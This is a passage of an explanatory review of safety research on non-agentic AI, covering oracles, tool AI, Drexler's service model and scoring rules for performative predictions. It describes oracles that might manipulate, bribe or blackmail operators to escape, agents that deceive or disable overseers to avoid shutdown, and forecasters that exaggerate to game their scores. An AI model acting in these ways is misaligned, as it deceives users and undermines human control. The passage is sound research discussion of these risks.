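# Safety research on non-agentic AI: oracles, tools, predictors and bounded systems

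## What separates an AI agent from a system that only answers or predicts?

Non-agentic AI is AI that answers questions, makes predictions or carries out bounded computations without pursuing goals of its own. Plenty of existing software, such as spam filters and weather models, fits this description. Safety researchers want to know whether far more capable systems could also work this way, because such systems might do much of the useful work in science and medicine without the risk that people lose control of them. Their proposals include AI that only displays results, AI that only answers questions, training that scores a system's method instead of its outcome, a design called the Scientist AI, and programs whose behaviour engineers can prove correct.

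An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal by choosing actions for their expected effect on the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write that the leading AI companies aim to build generalist agents, which would plan and act on their own across almost every task a person can do.

A weather model takes in measurements and returns a 70% chance of rain. A route planner takes in a map and a destination and displays a route on a screen. A self-driving car computes much the same route and then drives it. The planner and the car may use identical route-finding code. The three systems differ most obviously in what happens to their results, and less obviously in what their engineers optimised them to achieve. Researchers disagree about how much weight to give each difference.

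### Oracles, tools, genies and sovereigns

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts advanced AI systems by the job people give them. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a single command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* pursues an open-ended goal without further instructions. The weather model is an oracle, though a very narrow one. The car works like a genie because it drives to the airport when a passenger names it, then stops. The same software would start to resemble a sovereign if it controlled every vehicle in a city with the standing aim of keeping traffic moving.

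A *tool AI* computes and displays results, and a person makes every decision to act. The route planner is a tool AI because the driver can follow the route, pick another or stay at home.

Terms such as "oracle", "tool" and "predictor" describe a system's role without specifying how it works internally. An oracle can only answer questions, but the definition allows it to choose its answers to bring about some outcome. To rule this out, a designer needs a description of agency that covers more than the kind of output a system can produce.

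### The three components of agency

LawZero, the research organisation developing the Scientist AI, has offered a definition of agency. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, start from decision theory, where a rational agent is anything that acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose its actions accordingly. No real system does this perfectly, and Bengio and colleagues are willing to call a system an agent even if it does so only roughly. Both papers then divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree.

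*Affordances* are the ways a system can affect the world. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. They also warn against underestimating what a system can do with only a few affordances. An AI on an isolated computer can still influence the operators who read its output, and an AI confined to the internet can still do a great deal, as human hackers show. But if a program can only name a chess piece and a square, checking the safety of every possible output is trivially easy, as a comment under *Chess bots do not have goals* points out.

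*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's behaviour is best explained as pursuit of some outcome. In LawZero's version, a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry by favouring one state of its environment over another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess engine is goal-directed in this sense because it favours winning over losing. An ordinary classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, is not goal-directed, provided that its training score is the log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct category.

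The scoring rule can introduce a preference into the weather model's forecasts. Suppose rain follows on 70% of days with a certain pattern of pressure and wind. If the model forecasts rain with probability *q*, its average score on those days is 0.7 log *q* + 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* equals the true frequency, 0.7. If the engineers make rainy days count double, the average becomes 1.4 log *q* + 0.3 log(1 − *q*), and the best forecast rises to 1.4/1.7, or about 82%. The forecast now reflects a preference as well as the frequency of rain. Fornasiere and colleagues use this kind of double weighting as their example of a classifier that has a preference.

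Developers start building the large language models behind today's chatbots by training them to predict the next word. The model reads a stretch of human text and assigns a probability to each word that could follow, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a model at this stage is not goal-directed relative to its training text. They add that it can easily become so, for example through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour in proportion to the reward that follows it. A car trained this way might practise in a simulator, gaining points for arriving and losing them for collisions, until the manoeuvres that earned points dominated its driving. Even without such training, a pure predictor can produce goal-seeking text when a prompt sets a goal, because it imitates text written by people, who have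 goals.

*Intelligence*, the remaining component, covers learning, memory and reasoning. A self-driving car can act and has a destination to reach, but people don't fear that it will revolt because it knows about little besides driving. Bengio and colleagues cite autonomous driving as an example of narrow agentic AI, which people might operate safely as long as its limited abilities keep the risk of losing control small enough.

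The route planner is hard to classify. It favours short trips over long ones, so it has some goal-directedness by LawZero's definition, but it is harmless mostly because all it can do is display things on a screen. Treating agency as a matter of degree handles this case better than sorting systems into types.

LawZero's design limits affordances and goal-directedness while making the system as intelligent as possible. Bengio and colleagues argued that a system needs all three components to pose the dangers they describe, so removing one would be enough to mitigate most forms of loss of control. They restrict two for redundancy. A year later Fornasiere and colleagues, who include several of the same people, claimed more cautiously that removing one component "substantially reduces" the risk. They also mostly replace the earlier paper's goal of eliminating goal-directedness with a "marked lack"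 of it, although their abstract still describes the aim as a system incapable of holding goals. The cautious wording is more defensible. If agency comes in degrees, an engineer can show that a system has very little of a component, but showing that it has none is much harder.

### Why goals are the worry

Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, has plenty of money and computing power, and faces nobody able to interfere, so a capable agent has a reason to seek these things even without malice, whatever its designers asked it to do. Bostrom's version of this argument, reproduced in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, is that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bengio and colleagues single out self-preservation, because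 an AI that acts to avoid shutdown has a motive to deceive or disable the people who could shut it down. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives the example of an AI told to quickly invent a way to emulate a human brain on a computer. Its plan is more likely to work if it also includes steps to gather resources and remove threats, and humans count as both. The self-driving car formally has the same incentive, since it cannot reach the airport with its engine off, but it cannot work that out and has few ways to act on it. The argument therefore applies only to systems with enough intelligence and enough means of acting to follow it through. Even for those systems it establishes only a tendency, and *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concedes that someone still has to show that the intermediate aims would take a catastrophic form.

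### Is the difference only a label?

If goals are what make AI systems dangerous, it is important to be able to tell which systems have them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper, classed a chess-playing AI as goal-directed and a log-likelihood classifier as not. When the paper appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers debate, a commenter objected that anyone could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality. Always playing the move it rated highest would turn the classifier into a chess player without changing the model. Only the label on its outputs would change, from "classifications" to "moves". The commenter extended the point to language models, which can always be described as merely predicting the next word. The fact that a system can be described in non-agentic terms is therefore weak evidence that it is not an agent.

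This is a good objection, and it applies to the paper more strongly than the commenter mentioned. Bengio and colleagues accept in their definitions that an agent need not search through possible futures, and they cite a chess network that proposes a move instantly. That network and the move classifier could be the same program.

The main reply came from a user called mattmacdermott, whose name matches that of Matt MacDermott, one of the paper's co-authors. He said that the paper's arguments represented Yoshua Bengio's views more than his own, and he offered a different defence based on how a system is trained. He argued that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more its signal depends on outcomes, the longer the period over which it measures them, the tighter the feedback loop between system and world, and the more of the world that lies between the system and the outcome.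 His extreme example was training on a company's share price, with many actions every second over several years. A competent system trained this way would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning on current language models is much less likely to produce one, because it rewards outcomes over shorter runs and with looser ties to the outside world. Training that scores the output directly and ignores its later effects is less likely still, because it doesn't select the system for being effective at causing things.

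Two versions of the route planner illustrate this. Engineers train the first on records of past journeys and score it on the accuracy of its travel time estimates. They train the second by reinforcement learning on its own users, rewarding it when drivers who saw its display arrive sooner. Suppose many drivers won't leave the motorway for a faster back road unless the motorway looks badly jammed. The first planner will still display accurate times for both routes. The second may learn to exaggerate the jam, because drivers who see the inflated figure turn off and arrive earlier. Both planners only display a picture on a screen, so a customer comparing them in a shop might not notice any difference.

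In a later comment, mattmacdermott explained the test behind this example. A powerful agent's outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, so they have to change if people plan to respond to them differently. An oracle's outputs have to meet a standard such as truth, which does not depend on how people respond. He set aside self-fulfilling predictions, where the standard does depend on the response, and assumed that someone had built the oracle to specification. With those provisos, this test seems the most useful short way to tell the two kinds of system apart. It also explains why a weather model does not become an agent when people act on its forecasts.

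It does not hold for the chess example, however. Grading a chess move means judging how far it helps the player win, so the labels reflect the aim of winning. If the grades come from an engine that learned by playing for reward, the classifier is copying a system shaped by outcome-based training. mattmacdermott conceded that such copying could produce an agent, though he did not think such cases were representative. He also conceded that scaffolding (ordinary program code that controls what a model is asked and how its answers are used) might turn a non-agent into an agent, and that an agent might emerge by accident from harmless-looking training. So the commenter was right about the chess classifier, which is safe because it can only name moves and its knowledge is limited to chess.

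The two were closer by the end. The commenter agreed that agency is a spectrum and guessed that the paper's proposals all push systems towards its safer end, but still thought that the paper drew the line too sharply and that its precautions would fail against superhuman abilities. Others have abandoned the training-based view altogether. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, Gillen recalls with some dismay a public talk in which he told newcomers to the field that reinforcement learning was what made language models potentially dangerous, and that a predictor with a little fine-tuning would probably stay safe.

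A separate comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises a problem that the reply does not address. For a fixed amount of computing power, training that ignores outcomes probably produces less agency, but because agency is useful, it probably produces less ability too. If competitors or customers demand a given level of ability, such as enough to help cure cancer, a developer who avoids outcome-based training will need more computing power to reach it, and that may bring back some of the agency. The commenter suspected that the net effect depends on which ability the developer needs, and was unsure whether anyone could work it out without experiments.

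## Why not simply build tools?

Long before today's language models, people were arguing about whether AI could be powerful without acting. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a post explaining why GiveWell would not recommend that organisation to donors. The Institute worked on what it called Friendly AI, an agent whose goals match human values closely enough that people could safely let it reshape the world.

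Karnofsky thought this would be extremely dangerous even if the Institute did it well. He estimated that the chance of catastrophe would still be above 90% if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the safety argument and found nothing wrong. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He wanted developers to consider something more like Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to take it or change the settings.

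Karnofsky expressed the difference between an agent and a tool as two short programs. Both start by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. The agent then executes *A*, while the tool displays *A* with its likely consequences and some other actions that score well. The tool has no instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick its user. Even Watson, the IBM system that played *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its candidate answers with a score for each. He wrote that almost all software could run this way, so people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

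Karnofsky had already heard several objections in conversation. Some people expected powerful AI to come from a program that rewrites itself and assumed that such a program would be an agent. He answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Others worried that a tool would need to act to collect data. He answered that it could recommend what to collect and explain why. Still others said that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He largely accepted this, but doubted that anyone so reckless would wait for a theory of Friendliness, and concluded that the way to stop them was through security measures.

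Karnofsky's proposal limits what the previous section called affordances. It does not specify how the program's first line does its calculation, and his critics focused on that calculation.

### Plans that people cannot check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that even Google Maps cannot score every possible route. A programmer would probably start with A\*, a method that keeps extending the partial route whose length plus estimated remaining distance is smallest. Faster versions can return a route that is longer than the best one by up to a known factor. The route shown therefore depends on how the program searches as well as on how it scores routes.

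For harder problems, the search matters much more. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube, but researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that outdid them would have to do original computer science, as they did. By then, the first line of Karnofsky's program contains a detailed model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants and a powerful way of inventing plans. Yudkowsky said he would hire mostly the same kind of team to build such a planner safely as to build a safe agent.

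Displaying the result is not trivial either. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the honest answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, its users may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. They could demand plans that people can understand, but then the program also needs a criterion for ranking explanations. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers, with 99.999% reliability, that the patient will soon die. The patient commits suicide in despair, which makes the prediction true and removes the disease at no cost. Scoring explanations by their outcomes doesn't fix this, because a useful lie would then score well. The route planner that exaggerated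 a traffic jam had the same fault.

*What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* suggests one reply, which is to separate choosing an answer from choosing how to present it. The accurate route planner does this. It estimates *T*(*r*), the travel time if the driver takes route *r*, and prints the estimate for each route whatever the driver then decides. Engineers can therefore avoid this kind of manipulation if they control what the program optimises.

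Honest presentation doesn't make a plan safe, though. A commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* noted that most of the benefit of a very capable planner would come from big, complicated plans that people follow without really understanding them. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the AI itself may be the cleverest resource its owner has, so the best plan may be to let it act. For example, a planner asked how to keep a city's traffic moving might correctly recommend that it be given control of the traffic lights.

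The value of human approval therefore depends on what people can test. A laboratory can make the protein and see whether it folds correctly without following the reasoning behind it, but it can't try out a twenty-year economic plan. Yudkowsky's argument is convincing for such plans and much weaker for proteins. In an earlier comment under Karnofsky's post, he also said that he did not mean to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential" between tools and agents.

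His argument was stronger for ordinary software. A computer reallocates its memory without a user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Karnofsky had noticed the programs that display information to people, which are the easiest to notice. A systems administrator in the same discussion described how he creates programs that act on their own. He writes a program to answer a question, and once it answers reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible.

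### Why agents might win anyway

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, expanded this kind of observation into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He expects agents to outcompete tools economically because they don't have to wait for a human, and to be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from and what to compute.

The economic half of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes up a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can never make the whole process more than 1/*h* times faster. A human who accounts for half the delay in a trading system limits it to twice its present speed, however good the software gets. Keeping the human also slows the process by a larger factor as the machine gets faster. If an engineer needs five minutes to check a design, the check adds less than 2% to the total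 time when the computer takes five hours to produce the design, but makes the process take 61 times as long when the computer takes five seconds.

Besides speed, human error and customer demand also create pressure to replace tools with agents. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players mainly picked among the moves that their programs suggested. Gwern writes that from about 2007, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. The human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. He also observes that customers rarely want only advice. A driver would rather arrive without driving than receive excellent directions. He accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow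 the change. His argument is therefore a reason to expect steady pressure towards agents, but not a basis for predicting how fast any particular industry will adopt them.

Gwern's argument about learning is less familiar. A chemist who wants to find the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, somewhere between 0 and 1 gram, to within a milligram, would need about a thousand tests if she chose doses at random. If she started at half a gram and used each result to choose the next dose, she would halve the remaining range every time and need only ten. Gwern cites the general result that, in toy problems of this kind, choosing examples this way reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

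For some skills, a fixed set of data may be almost useless. Random movements of a robot arm will probably never include a successful grip, so the robot has to learn by making its best attempt, seeing the result and adjusting. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting human moves but became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as capable as the best tool, since an agent can choose to act as a tool and only answer questions. He adds that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

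Gwern's argument depends heavily on a broad use of the word "action". He counts a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine, and a training program's choice of how large a correction to make. By that standard the chemist's search is full of actions, but a program that ran it would stop after ten tests and would have no use for money or power. Yudkowsky makes a similar leap in an older essay, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, where he claims that even a question-answering AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky reasonably found that vague. Gwern shows that capable systems will probably make decisions at every level, but not that those decisions must serve a long-term goal in the outside world, which is what makes an agent dangerous.

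### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) based his account of advanced AI on that gap. Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He expected AI to become generally capable as a growing collection of services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Each would do a specific task with limited resources and then finish. A translation service might know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. One of the services would be developing new services, so the technology could improve itself quickly without any single system rewriting its own code. The model also allows for agents, as products that do particular jobs.

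Drexler tested the idea on medical research because an earlier paper had used a medical example as a warning. In that paper, developers tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer, and the instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments. Drexler found it hard to imagine real developers treating all of cancer research as one task for one machine.

His approach might develop a drug roughly as follows. One service reads the published experiments and ranks the proteins that a drug could block. A chemistry service receives the top-ranked protein and one day of computing time, returns 500 candidate molecules and shuts down. Another predicts how toxic each molecule would be. A planning service schedules laboratory tests within a fixed budget, a rival service looks for faults in the schedule, and another explains to a review board what the project would mean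 for patients. People decide what to fund, when to test on living subjects and whether doctors may prescribe the result, much as the law already requires. No service is assigned to cure the disease or runs long enough to pursue that goal.

Drexler argues that services should stick to their jobs because developers optimise them for quality and efficiency, which tends to remove off-task work that wastes computing power. Such optimisation removes useless distractions but not shortcuts that raise the score. If developers rate the planning service by how many experiments succeed, it may learn to schedule easy ones, and further optimisation will make that worse. To guard against persuasion, one such shortcut, Drexler would have advisory systems rate each option by the results it would have if someone took it, like *T*(*r*) above, so that talking someone into it would not raise its rating. He concedes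 that commercial competition may still favour systems that tell people what they like to hear.

Drexler also answered the argument that people are too slow to make the decisions. He expected machines to take over decisions that must be made faster than people can make them, as in missile defence and share trading. In strategy, he argued, quality matters more than speed, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer a list of excellent options. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy allows for an immediate counterstrike. Drexler predicted that senior people would keep their authority unless someone forced them out.

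Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the report with Drexler over several months before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

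One of Ngo's arguments is that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Drug design has the same problem. An unexpected toxicity result may mean that the molecule is bad, that the protein was the wrong target, or that the team misunderstood the disease, and somebody has to keep all three possibilities in mind. Engineers could let the parts learn how to communicate with each other, and in Ngo's experience systems trained as a whole usually beat systems divided by hand. But people might then not know what each part does. He remarked that if any useful computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain. He also expected developers to merge services that need similar abilities because it is more efficient.

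Ngo worried most about the system that combines the services. A service that directs hundreds of others through a ten-year drug programme needs broad knowledge and planning skill and works on a very long task, so it lacks most of the limits that made the other services safe. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide this overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether such a division can compete. He also doubted that companies would keep human managers. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep one, and it may give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

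Ngo seems right that the overseer is the weak point. But a drug programme has an advantage over a company's strategy, because it already passes through stages where outsiders can stop it.

### What has happened since

Drexler's forecast has had mixed success since large language models arrived. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though the technology had developed very differently from what he anticipated. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* is more critical. Its author had understood the report to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Instead, they now start from foundation models, which learn from huge amounts of general data and can then do many different jobs. A comment on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* goes further and sees a trend towards one huge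 system acting as a unified entity. Ngo's expectation that developers would merge services with similar abilities has held up better than the picture of separate models. But a general model can still be used for bounded tasks. Translating a letter, for example, is as limited a task as Drexler wanted, whatever else the model can do.

Companies have not stopped at bounded systems, however. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI laboratories are building agents because their users want them and it makes business sense. Karnofsky expected developers to keep "calculate" separate from "execute" because most software had done so, but they have chosen not to.

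Some recent AI systems do far more than display options. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists several examples. One AI run translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Another found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them on its own. In drug research, several AI agents have proposed new uses for existing medicines and compared their hypotheses in tournaments. Having a person check each step would have slowed all of this work considerably.

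The report picked these impressive cases to illustrate what AI can do, so they don't measure how many businesses have replaced tools with agents. They also don't much resemble the open-ended agent that Ngo feared. Each run had a definite task, and some of the results are unusually easy to check. The list includes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The drug tournament looks a little like Drexler's arrangement of competing services, though its services are agents.

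Falling computing costs may add to the pressure to automate the work that people still do. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively in their view, that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold each year. If it kept falling fourfold a year, work costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Any task that still needed a person would then become a bottleneck. This is Gwern's argument applied to money instead of time. Suppose a company now pays $90 for the computing behind a design and $10 for an engineer to check it. After four years, the computing would cost about 35 cents and the engineer would account for almost 97% of the bill.

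The estimate assumes that recent trends hold, and the authors warn that more advanced systems may need far more computing power. Whether a company removes the person also depends on why the person is there. It will readily drop an engineer whom it keeps only because the AI makes mistakes, but it cannot drop a doctor whose approval the law requires, however large the doctor's share of the cost becomes.

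Gwern's claim about learning holds up less well in some sciences. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and its GraphCast forecasts the next ten days of weather from the recent state of the atmosphere. Both learned mainly from large archives of past measurements, and neither has to act in the world to be useful. Both work on problems with plenty of good data and answers that can eventually be measured. Under those conditions, an agent has little to gain by replacing the predictor and can call on it when needed. A drug-design agent, for example, might decide which proteins to investigate and use AlphaFold to predict their shapes. The whole system is then agentic even though the predictor is not, a problem that a later section discusses.

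If markets favour agents wherever the law allows them, the case for tools depends on policy. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and encourage powerful tools that people can control. His proposals include limits on computing power and heavier legal liability for the riskiest systems. His position is sturdier than Karnofsky's prediction that software would naturally develop into tools, because it doesn't require tools to win in an open market.

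It needs governments to cooperate and enforce the rules. Ngo thought that nobody should rely on global coordination, which humans are generally bad at, to stop people building unbounded agents. Distinguishing tools from agents is also technically difficult. In Karnofsky's scheme, the two share their first and hardest step, and a programmer can turn a tool into an agent by replacing "display" with "execute", so an inspector who finds a capable tool has also found most of an agent. Limits on computing power avoid this problem, but they would restrict large tools, including those Aguirre wants people to have, as much as large agents.

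## Can an AI that only answers questions still steer events?

An oracle cannot carry out a plan itself, but it can still steer events because people act on its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, found that even this narrow approach to AI presents considerable challenges. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, cite that paper for a list of ways a clever oracle might get its operators to give it more control. It might manipulate them socially, feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail them, or give ordinary-looking answers whose effects eventually lead to its release.

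Changing the world through ordinary answers requires much less of an oracle than bribery, which requires it to already have goals and be able to bargain with its users. People might follow dangerous plans without understanding them, as the previous section discussed, but a single number can also do damage if enough people believe it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A *performative prediction* is one whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, credits Juan Perdomo and colleagues with introducing the term in 2020. For example, a forecast of inflation affects what people buy, and a forecast of crime affects where the police patrol. Some of these predictions fulfil themselves, while others defeat themselves, as when a warning about Covid leads a government to impose social distancing that prevents most of the predicted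 cases.

Suppose an oracle publishes the probability *p* that a certain bank will fail this month. Worried depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, so the true probability of failure becomes *q* = 0.05 + 0.9*p*. If the oracle announces 20%, the true figure is 23%. The forecast is accurate only if the oracle announces 50%.

Suppose engineers score the oracle by squared error, the square of the difference between *p* and the outcome (1 if the bank fails, 0 if it survives). *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits the expected squared error into (*p* − *q*)², which measures how wrong the announcement is, and *q*(1 − *q*), which measures how unpredictable the event is. A weather model can reduce only the first term, because its forecasts don't affect the rain, but the oracle can also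 reduce the second by making the event more predictable.

| Announcement *p* | True probability *q* | Inaccuracy (*p* − *q*)² | Unpredictability *q*(1 − *q*) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.0006 | 0.1994 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.0006 | 0.1994 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

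The honest answer gets the worst score of all. An oracle that optimises its score, taking its own influence into account, will therefore pick an extreme, and if it announces 1, the bank has a 95% chance of failing. This problem is not unique to the bank example. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be calibrated (so that, for instance, events it gives a 50% chance happen half the time) and still have the highest possible expected error once the effects of its predictions are taken into account.

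The score also doesn't depend on whether the depositors lose their savings, since announcing 0 and announcing 1 both give an error of 0.05. If the bank were just one percentage point more likely to fail whatever the oracle announced, announcing 1 would give an error of 0.04 and announcing 0 an error of 0.06. The oracle would then score best by announcing 1, which would largely cause the failure it predicted.

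All of this assumes that something selects announcements for the score they get after people have reacted. Training on historical records doesn't do this directly, because the outcomes came before the model's predictions. Hudson lists four ways this selection could still happen. A model might learn to search through possible announcements for the one with the best expected score. Competition might favour forecasters that influence events. A model trained only on historical data might generalise in an unintended way once it has evidence that its forecasts affect events. And developers might adopt training methods that don't rely on small corrections to the model. Competition seems the easiest to imagine, because it doesn't require the model to plan. If regulators tried out a hundred forecasting systems on banks like this one and kept those with the best records, they would keep the ones that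 exaggerate. But Hudson's list is not evidence that existing forecasting systems have this problem.

### Looking for a better scoring rule

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster that cannot influence the outcome gets its best expected score by reporting exactly what it believes. The logarithmic score, which the first section used for the weather model, is also proper. Its penalty for confident mistakes is so heavy that the oracle would never announce complete certainty, but in the bank example the best announcements are still about 1% and 99%.

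Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation in yes-or-no forecasts, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model where the user can also run audits. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether any rule could solve the problem more generally. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after making it, like the 50% in the bank example. They proved that every strictly proper rule (one under which the honest report is the only best report when forecasts have no influence) gives a dishonest forecast a better score in some situations that have exactly one honest forecast. They also proved that if the world's response to forecasts varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring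 forecast is almost never honest, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

Even a weak influence on events can make an exaggerated forecast score better than an honest one. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.64 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is the probability the oracle announces. The honest forecast is 80%, because announcing it makes the true probability 80%. Announcing 90% raises the true probability only to 82% but lowers the expected squared error from 0.160 to 0.154, so an oracle scored on squared error exaggerates by eight points. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with two outcomes and squared error, the gap between announcement and truth cannot exceed the strength of the influence multiplied by the announcement's distance from 50%. Here that limit is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which equals the gap. They also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and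 a thousand randomly generated responses to the forecast. In the 948 that finished in time, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

For forecasts with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a designer who knows an upper limit on the oracle's influence can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the designer likes. But the rule makes accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. With an influence of 0.9 and a tolerated error of 0.01, their construction makes accuracy about 40,000 times more important near two-thirds than near one-half. A model trained this way might be very bad at forecasting events with even odds. They proved that every rule with the same guarantee has this kind of fault, and that no proper rule can offer the guarantee when there are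 three or more outcomes. Some error then always remains, and it grows at least in proportion to the oracle's influence.

Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit by subtracting an estimate of the event's unpredictability from the squared error, so the oracle gains nothing by making the world easier to predict. In the bank example, only (*p* − *q*)² remains, and 50% becomes the best answer. Estimating the unpredictability takes at least two outcomes, so the scorer needs a group of similar banks that have received the same forecast. They proved that the incentive is right on average however noisy the estimate is, but it may still be weak in practice. In the bank example, announcing 100% instead of 50% raises the oracle's penalty by only 0.0025, whereas under ordinary squared error it lowers the penalty by 0.20.

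### Training towards answers that make themselves true

Engineers can also train the oracle by repeatedly publishing a forecast, observing the outcomes, and adjusting the forecast to fit them as though it had not affected them. The oracle then does not optimise the announcement and the reaction together. An oracle that begins by announcing 20% moves to 23%, then to 25.7%, closing a tenth of the remaining gap to 50% each time. A forecast that no longer changes under this process is *performatively stable*. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the honest ones. They also obtained honest or nearly honest forecasts from prediction markets in which each trader has little weight.

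The process doesn't always settle down. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), standard results require the world's response to be weak relative to how sharply the loss function penalises errors. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that outside such conditions, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute. Its main result is that learning algorithms that minimise regret still achieve stability, however predictions affect the world. Regret is how much worse an algorithm does over time than the best fixed choice in hindsight.

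But a stable forecast can still be harmful. In another bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, readers react in more complicated ways and three forecasts are honest, at 10%, 60% and 90%. If engineers retrain the oracle repeatedly, a first guess of 55% drifts down to 10%, while one of 65% drifts up to 90%. The oracle's starting point therefore largely decides whether the bank survives, even though nobody has optimised the oracle to bring the bank down.

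### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted to remove any incentive for the oracle to influence people. They considered a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade people to let it out.

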